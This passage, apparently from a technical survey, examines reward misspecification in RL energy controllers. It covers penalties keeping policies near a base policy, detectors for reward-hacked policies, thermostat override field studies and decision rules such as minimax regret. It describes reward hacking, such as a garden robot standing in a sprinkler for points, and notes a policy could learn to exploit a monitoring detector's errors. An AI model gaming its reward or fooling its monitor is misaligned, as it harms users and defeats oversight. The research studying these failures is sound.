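Aims left out of the objective don't always conflict with those included. The microgrid controller trained without a carbon term still saved some carbon, whereas the household batteries that cut bills usually raised emissions. The designer has to check for each grid whether the aims conflict.

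The stopping rule requires a limit on the angle between the two rewards, but distance estimates in continuous systems can be far from correct. The rule also guards against too much optimisation, whereas several of the energy controllers described earlier were optimised too little.

The risk that a controller will suddenly adopt a new strategy probably grows with the number of devices under one policy. A single compressor gives the controller few ways to exploit a faulty reward, but a utility that controls thousands of heat pumps can move a whole neighbourhood's demand to a few minutes past eight, which is more like the blocked slip road.

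### Staying close to a policy that already works

Laidlaw and colleagues observe that designers usually choose a reward because it works for behaviour they have already seen. They represent that behaviour with a base policy, such as human driving or the standard thermostat. A designer's reward is an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the user's objective over the states and actions that the base policy visits.

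Their remedy is to penalise the new policy for spending its time differently from the base policy. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

χ² = sum over all states and actions of (new share − base share)² / base share

Dividing by the base share makes the divergence more sensitive to changes in rare situations. If the base policy keeps the house below 18 °C for 1 per cent of the time and the new policy raises this to 10 per cent, that adds 0.81 to the divergence. The same nine-point rise from 40 to 49 per cent adds only 0.02. If the new policy visits a situation that the base policy never does, the divergence is infinite.

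Let G_d be the gain in the designer's average reward per step over the base policy, and G_u the gain in the user's. Each gain is in units of how much that reward normally varies, meaning its standard deviation under the base policy. Then:

G_u ≥ [G_d − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

The proof takes four steps:

1. Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one under the base policy.
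2. Subtract r times the user's reward from the designer's. What remains is the part of the designer's reward that the user's doesn't explain, and its variance is 1 − r².
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of this remainder by at most its standard deviation times √χ².
4. Any gain in the designer's reward beyond that amount must therefore come from the part that the two rewards share.

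Suppose r is 0.8, χ² is 0.25 and the designer's gain is 0.4. The square root in the formula is 0.3, so the user gains at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8, or 0.125. If r were 0.5, the square root would be 0.43, which is more than the designer's gain, so the formula would not rule out a small loss for the user.

The formula also deals with the misleading correlation of 0.98 in the heat pump example. Leaving the heating off would take the house to temperatures the thermostat never allows, so the divergence would be infinite and the guarantee would not apply. A policy trained with the penalty would have to keep the house at temperatures the thermostat allows.

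Maximising the lower bound can miss useful changes for the same reason. Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which a new policy would improve both rewards, but no policy can raise the bound above zero. Maximising the bound then prevents harm without guaranteeing any benefit. The right strength for the penalty also depends on r, which the designer can't calculate without knowing the user's objective.

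### Why penalising unusual actions isn't enough

Developers of language models already use a related penalty, which compares the two policies' actions in each situation. It is easier to calculate than a penalty on occupancy, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty of this type, there are cases where the penalised objective improves while the user ends up worse off. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step let the patient's glucose drift dangerously far outside the healthy range.

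The occupancy penalty is estimated by training a second network to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. The table shows scores on the user's objective, where higher is better. Each score is the median of five training runs at the best penalty strength, and each penalty column shows the best version of that penalty.

| Environment | Base policy | Designer's reward, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on user's objective |
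|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The tomato garden is a small grid world where a robot should water plants, but the designer's reward function also gives it points for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered.

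In traffic and glucose control, the occupancy penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the user's objective, but in the epidemic it achieved only about 21 per cent. In the garden it beat training on the user's objective, so that training isn't always a true upper limit. In a test on a language model, where the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, the chi-squared version raised the score from 16.37 to 16.94, slightly more than the usual penalty did, while training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16.

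These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers chose the penalty strength that scored best on the user's objective. A designer who could measure that objective would have little need for the method. The occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than the penalties on actions, so a designer would be more likely to guess a strength that works. But one version varied widely between runs in traffic, with a median score of −1,340 and a standard deviation of 22,600.

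### How good the base policy has to be

A policy that satisfies the bound will be nearly the best one for the user if the base policy already is. If the base policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the new policy poor, and a weak one lets it exploit the faulty reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the penalties with weaker base policies. Their driving policy imitated a few demonstrations of human-like driving, their insulin policy imitated a few runs of a conventional controller, and their gardening policy had learned to water only some of the tomatoes. For the epidemic, they kept the earlier study's base policy, which imitated real governments' strategies. They too chose the type and strength of penalty by looking at the user's objective. Even so, no penalty worked as well as correcting the reward with simulated preferences.

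The starting point of training also mattered. In their tomato garden, a network that started as a copy of the base policy didn't exploit the faulty reward at all, so the team had to start from random networks to study the problem.

The occupancy penalty may work well in buildings because they usually have a decent base policy already, such as the rule-based controller that beat the learned agents in the Sinergym offices. However, Laidlaw's test environments don't include a building. Also, if the base policy is a thermostat that never preheats, the penalty would discourage preheating. An engineer could deal with that by using a base policy that sometimes preheats the house at random within safe limits.

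### Detecting a bad policy after training

A designer could also train without a penalty and check each finished policy against a trusted one. Pan and colleagues built a test for such checks from 74 traffic and epidemic policies. After leaving out ambiguous cases, one of the researchers labelled 38 policies problematic and 36 acceptable. Their detectors run the unknown policy and measure, at regular intervals, how much its choice of action differs from the trusted policy's. One detector takes the average of these differences, and another takes the largest minus the smallest.

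The table gives the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A detector that guessed would score 50 per cent.

| Simulator and fault | Bad policies | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
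| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 7 of 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 6 of 13 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector performed close to chance on at least one task. Averaging did badly on the epidemic task, perhaps because a few early decisions about restrictions made most of the difference and averaging diluted them. A designer wouldn't know in advance which detector to use, because that depends on the fault the detector is supposed to find.

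The paper also reports F-1 scores, which combine the share of warnings that are correct with the share of bad policies caught. Some of these scores look better than they are. For the merging task with wrong weights, the best F-1 score was 0.824, but flagging all ten policies would give the same score.

A more basic weakness is that such detectors measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one, and an excellent policy may differ as much as a harmful one. They also compare actions rather than occupancy, so they could miss a policy like the insulin controller, whose small changes added up to dangerous glucose levels. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective, but point out that the policy would then learn to exploit the detector's errors.

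### Trusting the reward less where it is uncertain

A more recent proposal needs no base policy. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several networks to predict returns and collects several ratings of each action. The method gives the reward less influence on training where either the networks or the raters disagree among themselves. It reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in grid worlds with simulated raters. Singha also tested it on two simulated walking robots.

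The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where predictions or ratings are most uncertain. That is plausible for a reward learned from little data, but it doesn't fit most of the faults in this section. Average speed is easy to measure and predict, even though it is the wrong thing to reward. If a designer gives discomfort a weight of 0.02 and the resident would choose 2, all the networks could still predict the same return from leaving the heating off. Ratings would reveal the problem only if some came from people who shared the resident's priorities.

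## User overrides in homes with automated thermostats

A smart thermostat can record each time someone changes the temperature by hand, which is useful because few designers can collect ratings from every household they serve. Overrides protect residents, because someone who is too hot can cool the room whatever weight the designer gave to comfort. Designers can also use the overrides to see when the controller's choice differed from what the resident wanted.

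Most of the evidence comes from thermostats that followed schedules and programmed rules, not policies trained by RL. Residents react to the room temperature, the bill and the effort of changing a setting, so they should react similarly to a learned controller that produces the same temperatures. Override rates may differ, however, because a learned controller could make larger errors. One of the programmed systems could raise the temperature setting by at most 4 °F (2.2 °C), whereas a policy trained on a bad reward might leave the heating off.

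### Field experiments in California and Ontario

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022; revised November 2024) describes an experiment with 1,385 California households that were interested in a smart thermostat. Recruiters signed them up at malls, markets and festivals in 2012 and early 2013, and a random half were offered a free device with professional installation. Over 18 months, the thermostats lowered electricity use by 0.09 per cent and raised gas use by 1.70 per cent, and neither change was statistically significant. Engineering estimates had predicted savings of 1.3 per cent on electricity and 4.0 per cent on gas.

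Overrides may explain why the savings didn't appear. In logs from 372 of the homes, residents' typical programmed settings were close to the US Department of Energy's advice of 68 °F (20 °C) for heating and 78 °F (26 °C) for cooling. But residents overrode their schedules 1.7 times a day on average, usually towards a setting that used more energy. The tenth of households that overrode most often burned 0.45 therms more gas a day than the control group, which averaged 1.42 therms. Overriding may not have caused that difference, because people who like a hot house would both override more and burn more gas.

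Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, studied 2,133 Ontario homes that already had smart thermostats. Most Ontario households pay more for electricity at busy times, and the price is highest on summer weekdays from 11 am to 5 pm. In August 2019 the manufacturer, Ecobee, invited residents of 1,319 randomly chosen homes from the study to switch on new software that cools the house before the price rises and lets it warm up while the price is high. Residents use a slider from 1 to 5 to set how strongly the software acts. The default is 4, and 1 turns the price response off.

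Only 367 of the invited homes completed every step, which included naming their utility and tariff. In those homes, the air conditioner's compressor ran about 44 fewer minutes during the six peak hours, a cut of 88 per cent. Blonz and colleagues measured discomfort as the gap between the room's temperature and the household's usual setting for that hour, counted only when sensors detected movement. Discomfort during peak hours rose by 0.20 to 0.25 °F, or a little over 0.1 °C.

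| | California | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers compared | New smart thermostat with existing thermostat | Smart thermostats with and without price-response software |
| Electricity price | For over 90% of homes, depended on total use | Depended on the time of day |
| Energy result | No significant saving | 88% less compressor time at peak |
| Overrides | 1.7 a day | On about 5% of summer days |

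The Ontario and California results are compatible. Every home in Ontario already had a smart thermostat, so that experiment couldn't show whether buying one saves energy. The Ontario software was also built specifically to avoid the expensive hours, while most Californians gained nothing by moving their use to another time. Even in California, homes with the new thermostats used 4 per cent less electricity on 18 days when their utility asked customers to cut back. However, similar alerts from the state's grid operator had no significant effect, which makes that result less certain.

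The Ontario software also gave most people little reason to object. It raised the temperature setting by 1.7 °F on average, and the room took about three hours to warm up enough to cause discomfort. The two-thirds of households that were out for much of the day had no measurable increase in discomfort. Among the third that were usually at home, average discomfort between 7 am and 7 pm rose by 0.5 to 0.6 °F. All three groups got similar savings, so the households usually at home gave up more comfort for about the same benefit.

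### What the override counts include

The two override rates, though far apart, measure different things. Brandon and colleagues counted temporary changes at any hour, in either direction, for heating and cooling. Blonz and colleagues counted only the times someone lowered the cooling setting during peak hours, and only on days when the thermostat wasn't already on a manual "hold" at 10 am. Before the new software, the average Ontario thermostat spent about a third of its time on hold. The 5 per cent figure therefore understates how often residents took control.

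The override rate also includes overrides that had nothing to do with the software. In the weeks before the invitation, both groups of households already overrode their own schedules on 5 to 6 per cent of days. To measure objections to the software, a designer would need to know how many overrides it added to that background rate.

In California, the residents had written the schedules themselves. An override usually corrected the resident's own earlier choice, so it is weak evidence about the designer's objective. A few households set the heating to about 55 °F (13 °C) every morning, which in effect turned it off, and turned it up by hand when they came home at varying times. They used the override as a convenient switch, and the schedule probably suited them well.

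Similarly, sensors in Ontario homes detected a jump in movement just before overrides. Some of those residents had probably just walked into a warm house. The software might have balanced cost and comfort correctly for them but failed to predict when they would return. If so, a better forecast of their arrival would help, whereas giving comfort more weight would waste electricity cooling an empty house.

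The California thermostat also showed residents a prompt to make an override permanent, but only when the new setting used less energy. Updating schedules this way treats energy-saving overrides as lasting preferences and the others as lapses, so the schedule moves towards the designer's aim even if residents override equally in both directions.

The Ontario override protected users from the software's higher temperature setting. The software kept the setting 1.7 °F above the control group's, except during hours with an override, when the difference disappeared.

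### What the Ontario households were paid for discomfort

The software saved each active household 22 to 29 Canadian cents per summer weekday. For people who were usually at home, the extra discomfort was 3 to 4 Celsius degree-hours a day, so they saved roughly 6 to 9 cents per degree-hour. If they knowingly accepted the change, avoiding a degree-hour of discomfort was worth no more than about that amount to them.

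The heat pump rewards described earlier priced a degree-hour at one euro and at three dollars, both more than ten times the Ontario figure. The Ontario figure can't simply replace those prices, because people probably mind the first half-degree much less than the fourth degree, and a heat pump controller has to weigh both. The estimate of discomfort is also imprecise, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.2 to 0.8 °F. Unlike the other two prices, though, the Ontario figure comes from what households put up with in their own homes.

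The calculation treats a lack of overrides as consent. Blonz and colleagues defend this by arguing that overriding can't be very difficult, since people do it from time to time. Of the 2,133 households, 1,649 did so at least once. This is good evidence that most residents knew how to override and would do it if they were uncomfortable enough, but weaker evidence that they consented to a difference of half a degree, which a person may dislike but not enough to reach for a phone.

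### The Colorado lockout of August 2022

On 30 August 2022, temperatures around Denver reached the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32 °C) and a power plant unit in Pueblo unexpectedly went offline. The utility, Xcel Energy, responded by locking the thermostats of about 22,000 customers for several hours. The customers had all joined AC Rewards, a programme that lets Xcel adjust their air conditioning when demand is high.

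Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Tony Talarico tried to cool a partner's home but found the thermostat stuck at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C), according to KNSI's *22000 Colorado Xcel Energy Customers Lose Control of Thermostat* (2022). Denver7 reported in a follow-up that one woman assumed her air conditioner had broken and spent $99 on a service call, which is about four times the programme's annual credit.

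Xcel defended the lockout by pointing out that customers had volunteered to give up some control in return for $100 for joining and $25 a year. Emmett Romine, a vice president at the company, said that a short period of discomfort helped everybody by making the system more reliable, and that this was the first lockout in the programme's six years. This defence is strongest if the alternative was a rolling blackout, which would have cut off the air conditioning and everything else electrical.

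Talarico's complaint was about consent as well as heat. Talarico had no idea that the company could lock the thermostat, and thought "emergency" should mean a danger to life, such as a massive wildfire. Xcel had disclosed the possibility. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the company promised on its website that customers could opt out at any time, then warned that on rare occasions an emergency might cause an event they couldn't override. But customers had been able to override every event for six years, and had learned to expect that they could. A household could reasonably have joined because it expected to keep control on the hottest day of the year, which was when Xcel locked the thermostats.

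The utility has reason to limit overrides beyond a single emergency, because grid operators want to know how much demand a programme can remove and can't rely on a reduction that thousands of people may cancel at once. When South Dakota's regulator asked about this, Xcel Energy (2019) said it could call mandatory events there if the regional grid operator required them. In another reply, it said it would track opt-outs and could remove customers who abused them. A customer who wants to keep the annual credit then has a reason to put up with discomfort, and the number of overrides falls without any improvement in the controller.

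AC Rewards is still running, and Xcel Energy's current enrolment page tells customers that they can "opt out of any event, any time". Xcel may still be able to lock thermostats, though, because it made much the same promise in 2022 with an exception that allowed it to do so. Google, which makes Nest thermostats, described a version of the programme in which Xcel could call "critical" events at any hour but residents could still stop participating by changing the temperature. The grid also remains under pressure. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, notes that Xcel projects a shortage of capacity and plans to meet it partly through programmes like AC Rewards.

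Seattle City Light, by contrast, limits adjustments to between 1 and 3 degrees and promises never to override a customer's decision to opt out, according to its *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ*. This makes the utility less certain how much demand it can remove, but customers can still opt out on the days they most need to.

The lockout also made the override log a poor measure of discomfort. A log of successful overrides would contain none from the locked homes during those hours, although many residents were hotter than on any ordinary day of the programme. An algorithm trained on such a log could rate the harshest event of the summer as acceptable to residents. Recording failed attempts would reduce this error but would miss people who saw the message and gave up.

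### How much load reduction overrides cancel

Overrides matter more when a utility imposes larger changes. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, a 2026 conference paper by Méndez, Meier and colleagues, states that overrides cancel nearly half of the potential load reduction in programmes where utilities control thermostats directly. The figure comes from earlier studies, published in 2019 and 2021. That research also found that the size of the temperature change helps predict when people override.

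These overrides halve the utility's load reduction, but they also limit the harm to residents from an objective that gave their comfort too little weight. A utility that removed the override button might record twice the load reduction, but the extra reduction would come from the residents who minded the changes most. The Ontario results suggest that making smaller changes in more homes could achieve the same reduction with fewer overrides.

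### Asking residents before the event

A controller can also ask for permission in advance. *EnergyBridge* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for companies that pool flexible demand from many homes and offer it to the grid. A controller forecasts how much demand a household can cut, then proposes a plan for its heating or cooling, car charging and appliances. The household can accept, ask for changes or refuse. If it refuses, the home runs as usual.

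A language model simulates household members with different routines and priorities, and a building simulator calculates the effects of each plan. The table shows results for 70 requests per controller. A forecast counts as accurate if the actual reduction was within 20 per cent of it.

| Controller | Requests accepted | Accurate forecasts among accepted requests | Requests both accepted and accurate |
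|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyBridge agent | 71.4% | 90.0% | 64.3% |
| HEMA, another language-model assistant | 37.1% | 69.2% | 25.7% |
| MPC | 27.1% | 63.2% | 17.1% |
| Policy trained by RL | 24.3% | 70.6% | 17.1% |
| Rules with optimisation | 22.9% | 93.8% | 21.4% |

The rule-based controller made the most accurate forecasts, but the simulated households refused more than three-quarters of its requests. They accepted the learned policy's requests only slightly more often. The EnergyBridge agent uses conventional controllers as tools, then adapts their plans to the information it has about the household and explains them in terms of what the members care about.

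Wu and colleagues compared the simulated decisions with those of 584 people, who accepted 72.1 per cent of the EnergyBridge agent's plans, 45.2 per cent of HEMA's and 25.7 per cent of MPC's. The simulated acceptance rates put the three in the same order, with an average error of 5.3 percentage points. The people were also playing assigned roles, and none had to sit in a hot room afterwards, so the results can't show how many residents would override a plan they had accepted.

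One experiment casts doubt on acceptance as a measure of how well a plan suits residents. Wu and colleagues kept the temperatures and appliance schedules the same but removed parts of the information behind the proposal. Simulated households accepted 77.1 per cent of requests when all the information was included, and 37.1 per cent when a generic explanation replaced the personal one. Since the plan was the same, any regret from carrying it out was also the same. The personal explanation may have helped residents see that a plan suited them, or it may have persuaded them to accept one that didn't. A company that rewarded its controller for acceptance would encourage both effects.

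### What a lack of overrides can establish

Suppose leaving the thermostat alone causes a resident a loss L, in discomfort or money, and changing it takes effort the resident values at k. A resident who notices the problem and has a working control will override the thermostat if L is greater than k, so a day without an override shows only that L was no greater than k. If k were 25 cents, a resident could lose almost that much on each of Ontario's 93 summer weekdays with air conditioning without ever touching the thermostat. The loss would total about $23 over the season, while the software's estimated savings for the whole summer were only $20 to $27.

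Effort also affects whether people join these programmes. According to an evaluation notice from Xcel Energy, enrolment in AC Rewards tripled between May and August 2020, after the company simplified a cumbersome sign-up process and its partners renewed their marketing. Customers' attitudes to warmer homes probably changed little over those three months.

Many people never revisit their settings. Méndez and colleagues studied nine years of data from 1,263 California thermostats and found that 63.4 per cent belonged to households that used only the factory's default schedule names and hardly varied the temperature between them. As a group, these households did not detectably change their settings in response to the pandemic in 2020, when many people began spending all day at home. They may have had little to adjust, because their "home" and "away" temperatures were so similar. But a designer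 who treated the unchanged settings as new evidence each year of what people wanted would probably be measuring a choice made once, at installation.

This is also a problem for the Ontario measure of discomfort, because it treats a household's usual setting as its preferred temperature. If the household never chose that setting deliberately, the software could move the room closer to the temperature they like and still appear to make them less comfortable.

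The slider data from Ontario are also hard to interpret. About 72 per cent of enrolled households never moved the slider, and the average setting stayed just below the default of 4. The default may have suited most households, but many had no reason to touch the slider, because the price-response software was active in far fewer than the 1,151 households in the records. Of the 318 that did move it, 55 per cent chose more comfort and 45 per cent chose more savings. The default was too aggressive for some and too cautious for others, which the average does not show.

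Overrides also reveal some kinds of misspecification much better than others. A resident feels a hot room within minutes but may not see the cost of overcooling until the bill arrives, and even then can't tell which hours caused it. A frugal user whose controller cools too much will therefore override it less than a comfort-minded user whose controller cools too little, even if both lose the same amount by their own standards. A designer who adjusted the weights after every override would tend to increase energy use.

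A thermostat lets people object directly only to the temperature. Someone woken at night by the compressor may turn the heating down to silence it. In the log, that looks like a preference for a cooler bedroom, so a system that infers objectives from behaviour could learn to make the room colder. People can't feel carbon emissions or wear on the equipment, so a household that cares about them might never override a controller that ignores both.

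Designers could randomly assign households different defaults to test how strongly a lack of overrides indicates satisfaction. If households that start at 2 on the slider mostly stay at 2, and those that start at 4 mostly stay at 4, their inaction is weak evidence of which setting suits them. If both groups drift towards the same setting, that setting is much better evidence of what they want.

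## Choosing one policy when the user's objective is unknown

Records of users overriding a controller are hard to interpret, and a new home has none. A heat pump manufacturer still has to install a control policy there, often the same one in every home, knowing only roughly what kinds of household will use it. Since a policy that suits one household may serve another badly, the manufacturer needs a rule for choosing which policy to install.

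### Four rules and three policies

Suppose there are two kinds of user, and 60 per cent of homes belong to the first. Policy A gives user 1 a return of 10 and user 2 a return of 0. Policy B gives them 4 and 2, and policy C gives them 9 and 1. A designer could choose by any of four rules:

- Best average: take the policy with the highest return averaged over all homes.
- Best worst case, or maximin: take the policy whose lowest return is highest.
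- Smallest worst regret, or minimax regret: compare each user's return with the best they could have had, and take the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.
- Best conditional value at risk (CVaR): average only the worst outcomes, such as those in the worst half of homes, and take the policy for which that average is highest.

| Policy | User 1 | User 2 | Average | Worst case | Largest regret | Average of worst half |
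|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 2 | 6 | 2.4 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 5.8 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |

Policy A has the best average, B has the best worst case and C has the smallest maximum regret. C is also best by CVaR here, but that result depends on the share of homes counted as the worst. B is best if the share is below 48 per cent, C if it is between 48 and 80 per cent, and A if it is higher.

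The average and CVaR require the probability of each kind of user. The other two rules need only a list of possible users, which makes them easier to apply, but they give rare users as much weight as common ones. If 99 per cent of homes belonged to user 1, minimax regret would still pick C, which leaves each of those homes a point worse off to make user 2 a point better off.

*Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) argues that average and worst-case rules can both pick a policy that performs far worse than the best one available under some model. In this example, user 2 gets nothing under A, and user 1 loses six points under B. The paper instead limits how far a policy can fall below the best one under each model. With a limit of one point, only C is acceptable.

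### Rescaling one user's returns

Multiplying a user's reward by ten doesn't change which policies that user prefers. But multiplying only user 2's returns by ten makes three of the four rules pick a different policy. The table shows the effect of this and other changes.

| Change | Average | Worst case | Minimax regret | Worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C | C |
| Multiply user 2's returns by 10 | B | C | B | C |
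| Add 10 to user 2's returns | A | A | C | A |
| Rescale each user from 0 (worst policy) to 1 (best) | C | C | C | C |
| Add policy D, then rescale in the same way | B | B | B | B |

Policy D earns −90 for user 1 and 0 for user 2, so nobody would choose it. Adding it widens user 1's range, which makes the rescaled difference between A and B very small for that user, and every rule then favours user 2. Rescaling by range therefore removes the arbitrary units but makes the choice depend on which bad policies are on the list.

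The choice of unit can determine whether a house has any heating. Suppose a manufacturer thinks the household in the simulated Brussels house is equally likely to have w = 0.02 or w = 2, and can either leave the heat pump off or install the MPC controller set to w = 2. The table gives each household's penalty, where lower is better. Dividing points by the household's own weight converts them to degree-hours.

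| Option | Points, w = 0.02 | Points, w = 2 | Degree-hours, w = 0.02 | Degree-hours, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never heating | 48 | 4,780 | 2,390 | 2,390 |
| MPC set to w = 2 | 104 | 117 | 5,190 | 58 |

In points, all four rules favour heating the house. In degree-hours, all four favour leaving it cold.

Counting in points, which are units of electricity, treats a kilowatt-hour as mattering equally to both households, while counting in degree-hours treats an hour of cold as equally bad for both. The first assumption suits a frugal household that doesn't mind the cold, and the second suits one that minds it as much as anyone but is short of money. These two kinds of household would behave identically, because behaviour reveals only how someone trades electricity against comfort. The decision rule doesn't determine how to compare people, so someone has to make that judgement.

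Researchers sometimes make that judgement by giving everyone the same scale. In a shared building, *Humans-in-the-Building* (2024) scores each occupant as +1 if cold, −1 if hot and 0 if comfortable, then looks for temperatures at which the scores sum to zero. This prevents anyone from gaining influence by exaggerating, but a person who is slightly chilly counts as much as one who is shivering. *Building2Building* addresses a related problem across buildings by dividing the energy and comfort terms by constants based on building type and a baseline policy's performance, so that one weight describes a similar trade-off everywhere. Two residents of the same building could still differ in how much the trade-off matters to them.

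### When only one weight is unknown

For a heat pump with return −E − wD, most of the rules reduce to choosing a weight for training. The return averaged over possible users is −E minus the average weight times D, so training on the average weight gives the best average return. A higher weight lowers the return of every policy that causes any discomfort, so the worst case is always the user with the highest weight, and maximin means training on that user's weight. For the same reason, CVaR over the worst tenth of homes means training on the average weight of the tenth with the highest weights.

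If returns are measured in degree-hours, they become −E/w − D, and the user with the lowest weight is the worst case. For the two Brussels households, the average rule is then equivalent to training on w = 0.04. The warm house scores better than the unheated one only when w is above 0.043. If returns are measured in points instead, the average rule is equivalent to training on w = 1.01.

Minimax regret doesn't determine the weight as directly, but it requires only the range of possible weights. A policy's regret is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return. The best return is convex in w and the policy's return is linear, so regret is convex and must be largest at one end of the range. A manufacturer who knows only that weights lie between 0.02 and 2 can therefore check a policy's regret for just the households at those two extremes. With several unknown weights, the designer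 has to check every corner of the permitted region, and the number of corners can grow quickly with the number of weights.

These shortcuts assume that training finds the best policy for the weight it is given, which the Brussels controllers didn't always do.

### Minimax regret with an imprecise reward

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) developed a method for calculating minimax regret when each reward is known only to lie within certain limits. They prefer minimax regret to maximin because a reward function under which every policy does badly can largely determine maximin's choice. Regret penalises a policy only if another would have done better under the same reward function. If the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any permitted reward function.

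Their method has four steps:

1. Start with a short list of possible rewards, each with its best policy.
2. Find the policy whose largest regret over the list is smallest.
3. Search all the permitted rewards for the one that gives this policy the most regret.
4. If that regret is larger than any on the list, add the new reward and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Step 3 is slow because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. Allowing these variables to take fractional values made it much faster, and the error in minimax regret averaged well under 10 per cent.

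The calculation also shows which missing information matters. Regan and Boutilier simulated a user who answered questions of the form "is this reward at least b?" Each answer halved the range of one reward. Their program chose questions about rewards that had a wide range and applied in situations that either the current policy or its strongest rival often visits. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, and could prove that a policy was optimal after fewer than 100.

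A larger problem, sharing computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 per cent of the combinations. When the program used maximin to guide its questions, they covered 68 per cent. The simulated user never made a mistake or changed its answer, so a real person would probably need more questions.

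A program can achieve low regret without learning the user's objective. In the random problems, the ranges of the unknown rewards were still 67.8 per cent of their original total width at the end. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a regret guarantee for one set of available policies generally doesn't carry over to another. If a household adds a battery to its heat pump, for example, questions that once seemed irrelevant may become important.

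Minimax regret is harder to calculate when the system's behaviour is uncertain too. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that finding the best single policy for a list of possible models is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof uses policies that can't act at random and models with different dynamics. The problem is much easier with one house model, a short list of possible users and policies that can act at random, because each user's regret is then linear in the occupancy measure and linear programming can find the answer.

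One shortcut is to find the best policy for each possible model and keep the one with the smallest worst-case regret. Lutz and colleagues tried this on three machine-maintenance problems with uncertain costs, and no other policy they were considering could do better. In a taxi simulation, however, the shortcut gave a worst-case regret of 21.3, compared with 12.5 for the best single policy.

Preparing a second policy reduced regret more than any later addition, provided that the operator learned which model was correct before choosing a policy. In two of the benchmarks, the second policy eliminated regret. Offering both A and B would do the same in the example above, because each user would get their best policy.

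### When planning for the worst changes nothing

Suppose a designer suspects that the reward is wrong but doesn't know where, and so allows the reward for each state and action to be off by up to ε, independently of the others. In the worst case for any policy, every reward it collects is ε too high. These errors add up to ε/(1 − γ) over time, as in the earlier ceiling on regret. Every policy's return falls by this same amount, so the ranking doesn't change and the worst-case rule picks the policy that was already best under the specified reward. Planning for the worst case helps only if the designer knows something about where the errors are. For example, if the possible error is larger in some situations, the rule subtracts more there and the chosen policy tends to avoid those situations.

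A minimax-regret policy may randomize between actions even when the error limit is the same for every action. For example, suppose two actions have estimated values of 1 and 0.9, and each estimate could be off by up to 0.2. Always taking the first action risks a regret of 0.3, because the second could be worth 1.1 and the first only 0.8. Taking the first action 62.5 per cent of the time and the second otherwise reduces the worst expected regret to about 0.19.

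The worst-case rule can also favour random choices if the errors share a limited budget. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, consider rewards whose errors in each state, squared and added up, can't exceed α². They prove that planning for the worst case is then the same as subtracting a penalty in each state:

penalty = α × √(sum of the squared probabilities of the actions)

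With α = 0.5 and the same two actions, always taking the first guarantees 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An even mixture guarantees 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.6, with less subtracted because the error budget has to cover both actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a tutorial, gives a starker example in which the best guarantee comes from tossing a coin to choose between two actions.

Such a guarantee holds on average over many random choices. A heat pump that actually made those random choices might switch on and off far more often than necessary, adding compressor wear that the reward may omit.

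Penalties on the policy are a form of regularisation, which RL algorithms already use to make training more stable. They also require much less computation than searching for the worst case at every step. In a five-by-five grid where both the rewards and the dynamics were uncertain, Derman and colleagues' method finished planning in 0.03 seconds, while conventional robust planning took 118.6 seconds.

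The link doesn't guarantee that a regularised controller is safe for an unknown user. SAC, one of the algorithms tested in Brussels, adds a term that rewards random actions. Derman and colleagues show that this term corresponds to a set of possible rewards, but the set changes with the policy and gives a bonus to actions the policy rarely takes. The set doesn't represent residents who care more about comfort than the designer assumed.

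### Combining the average with the worst outcomes

If the designer can estimate how likely each objective is, there is no need to choose between the average and the worst case. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a method called BROIL that maximises

λ × average return + (1 − λ) × CVaR

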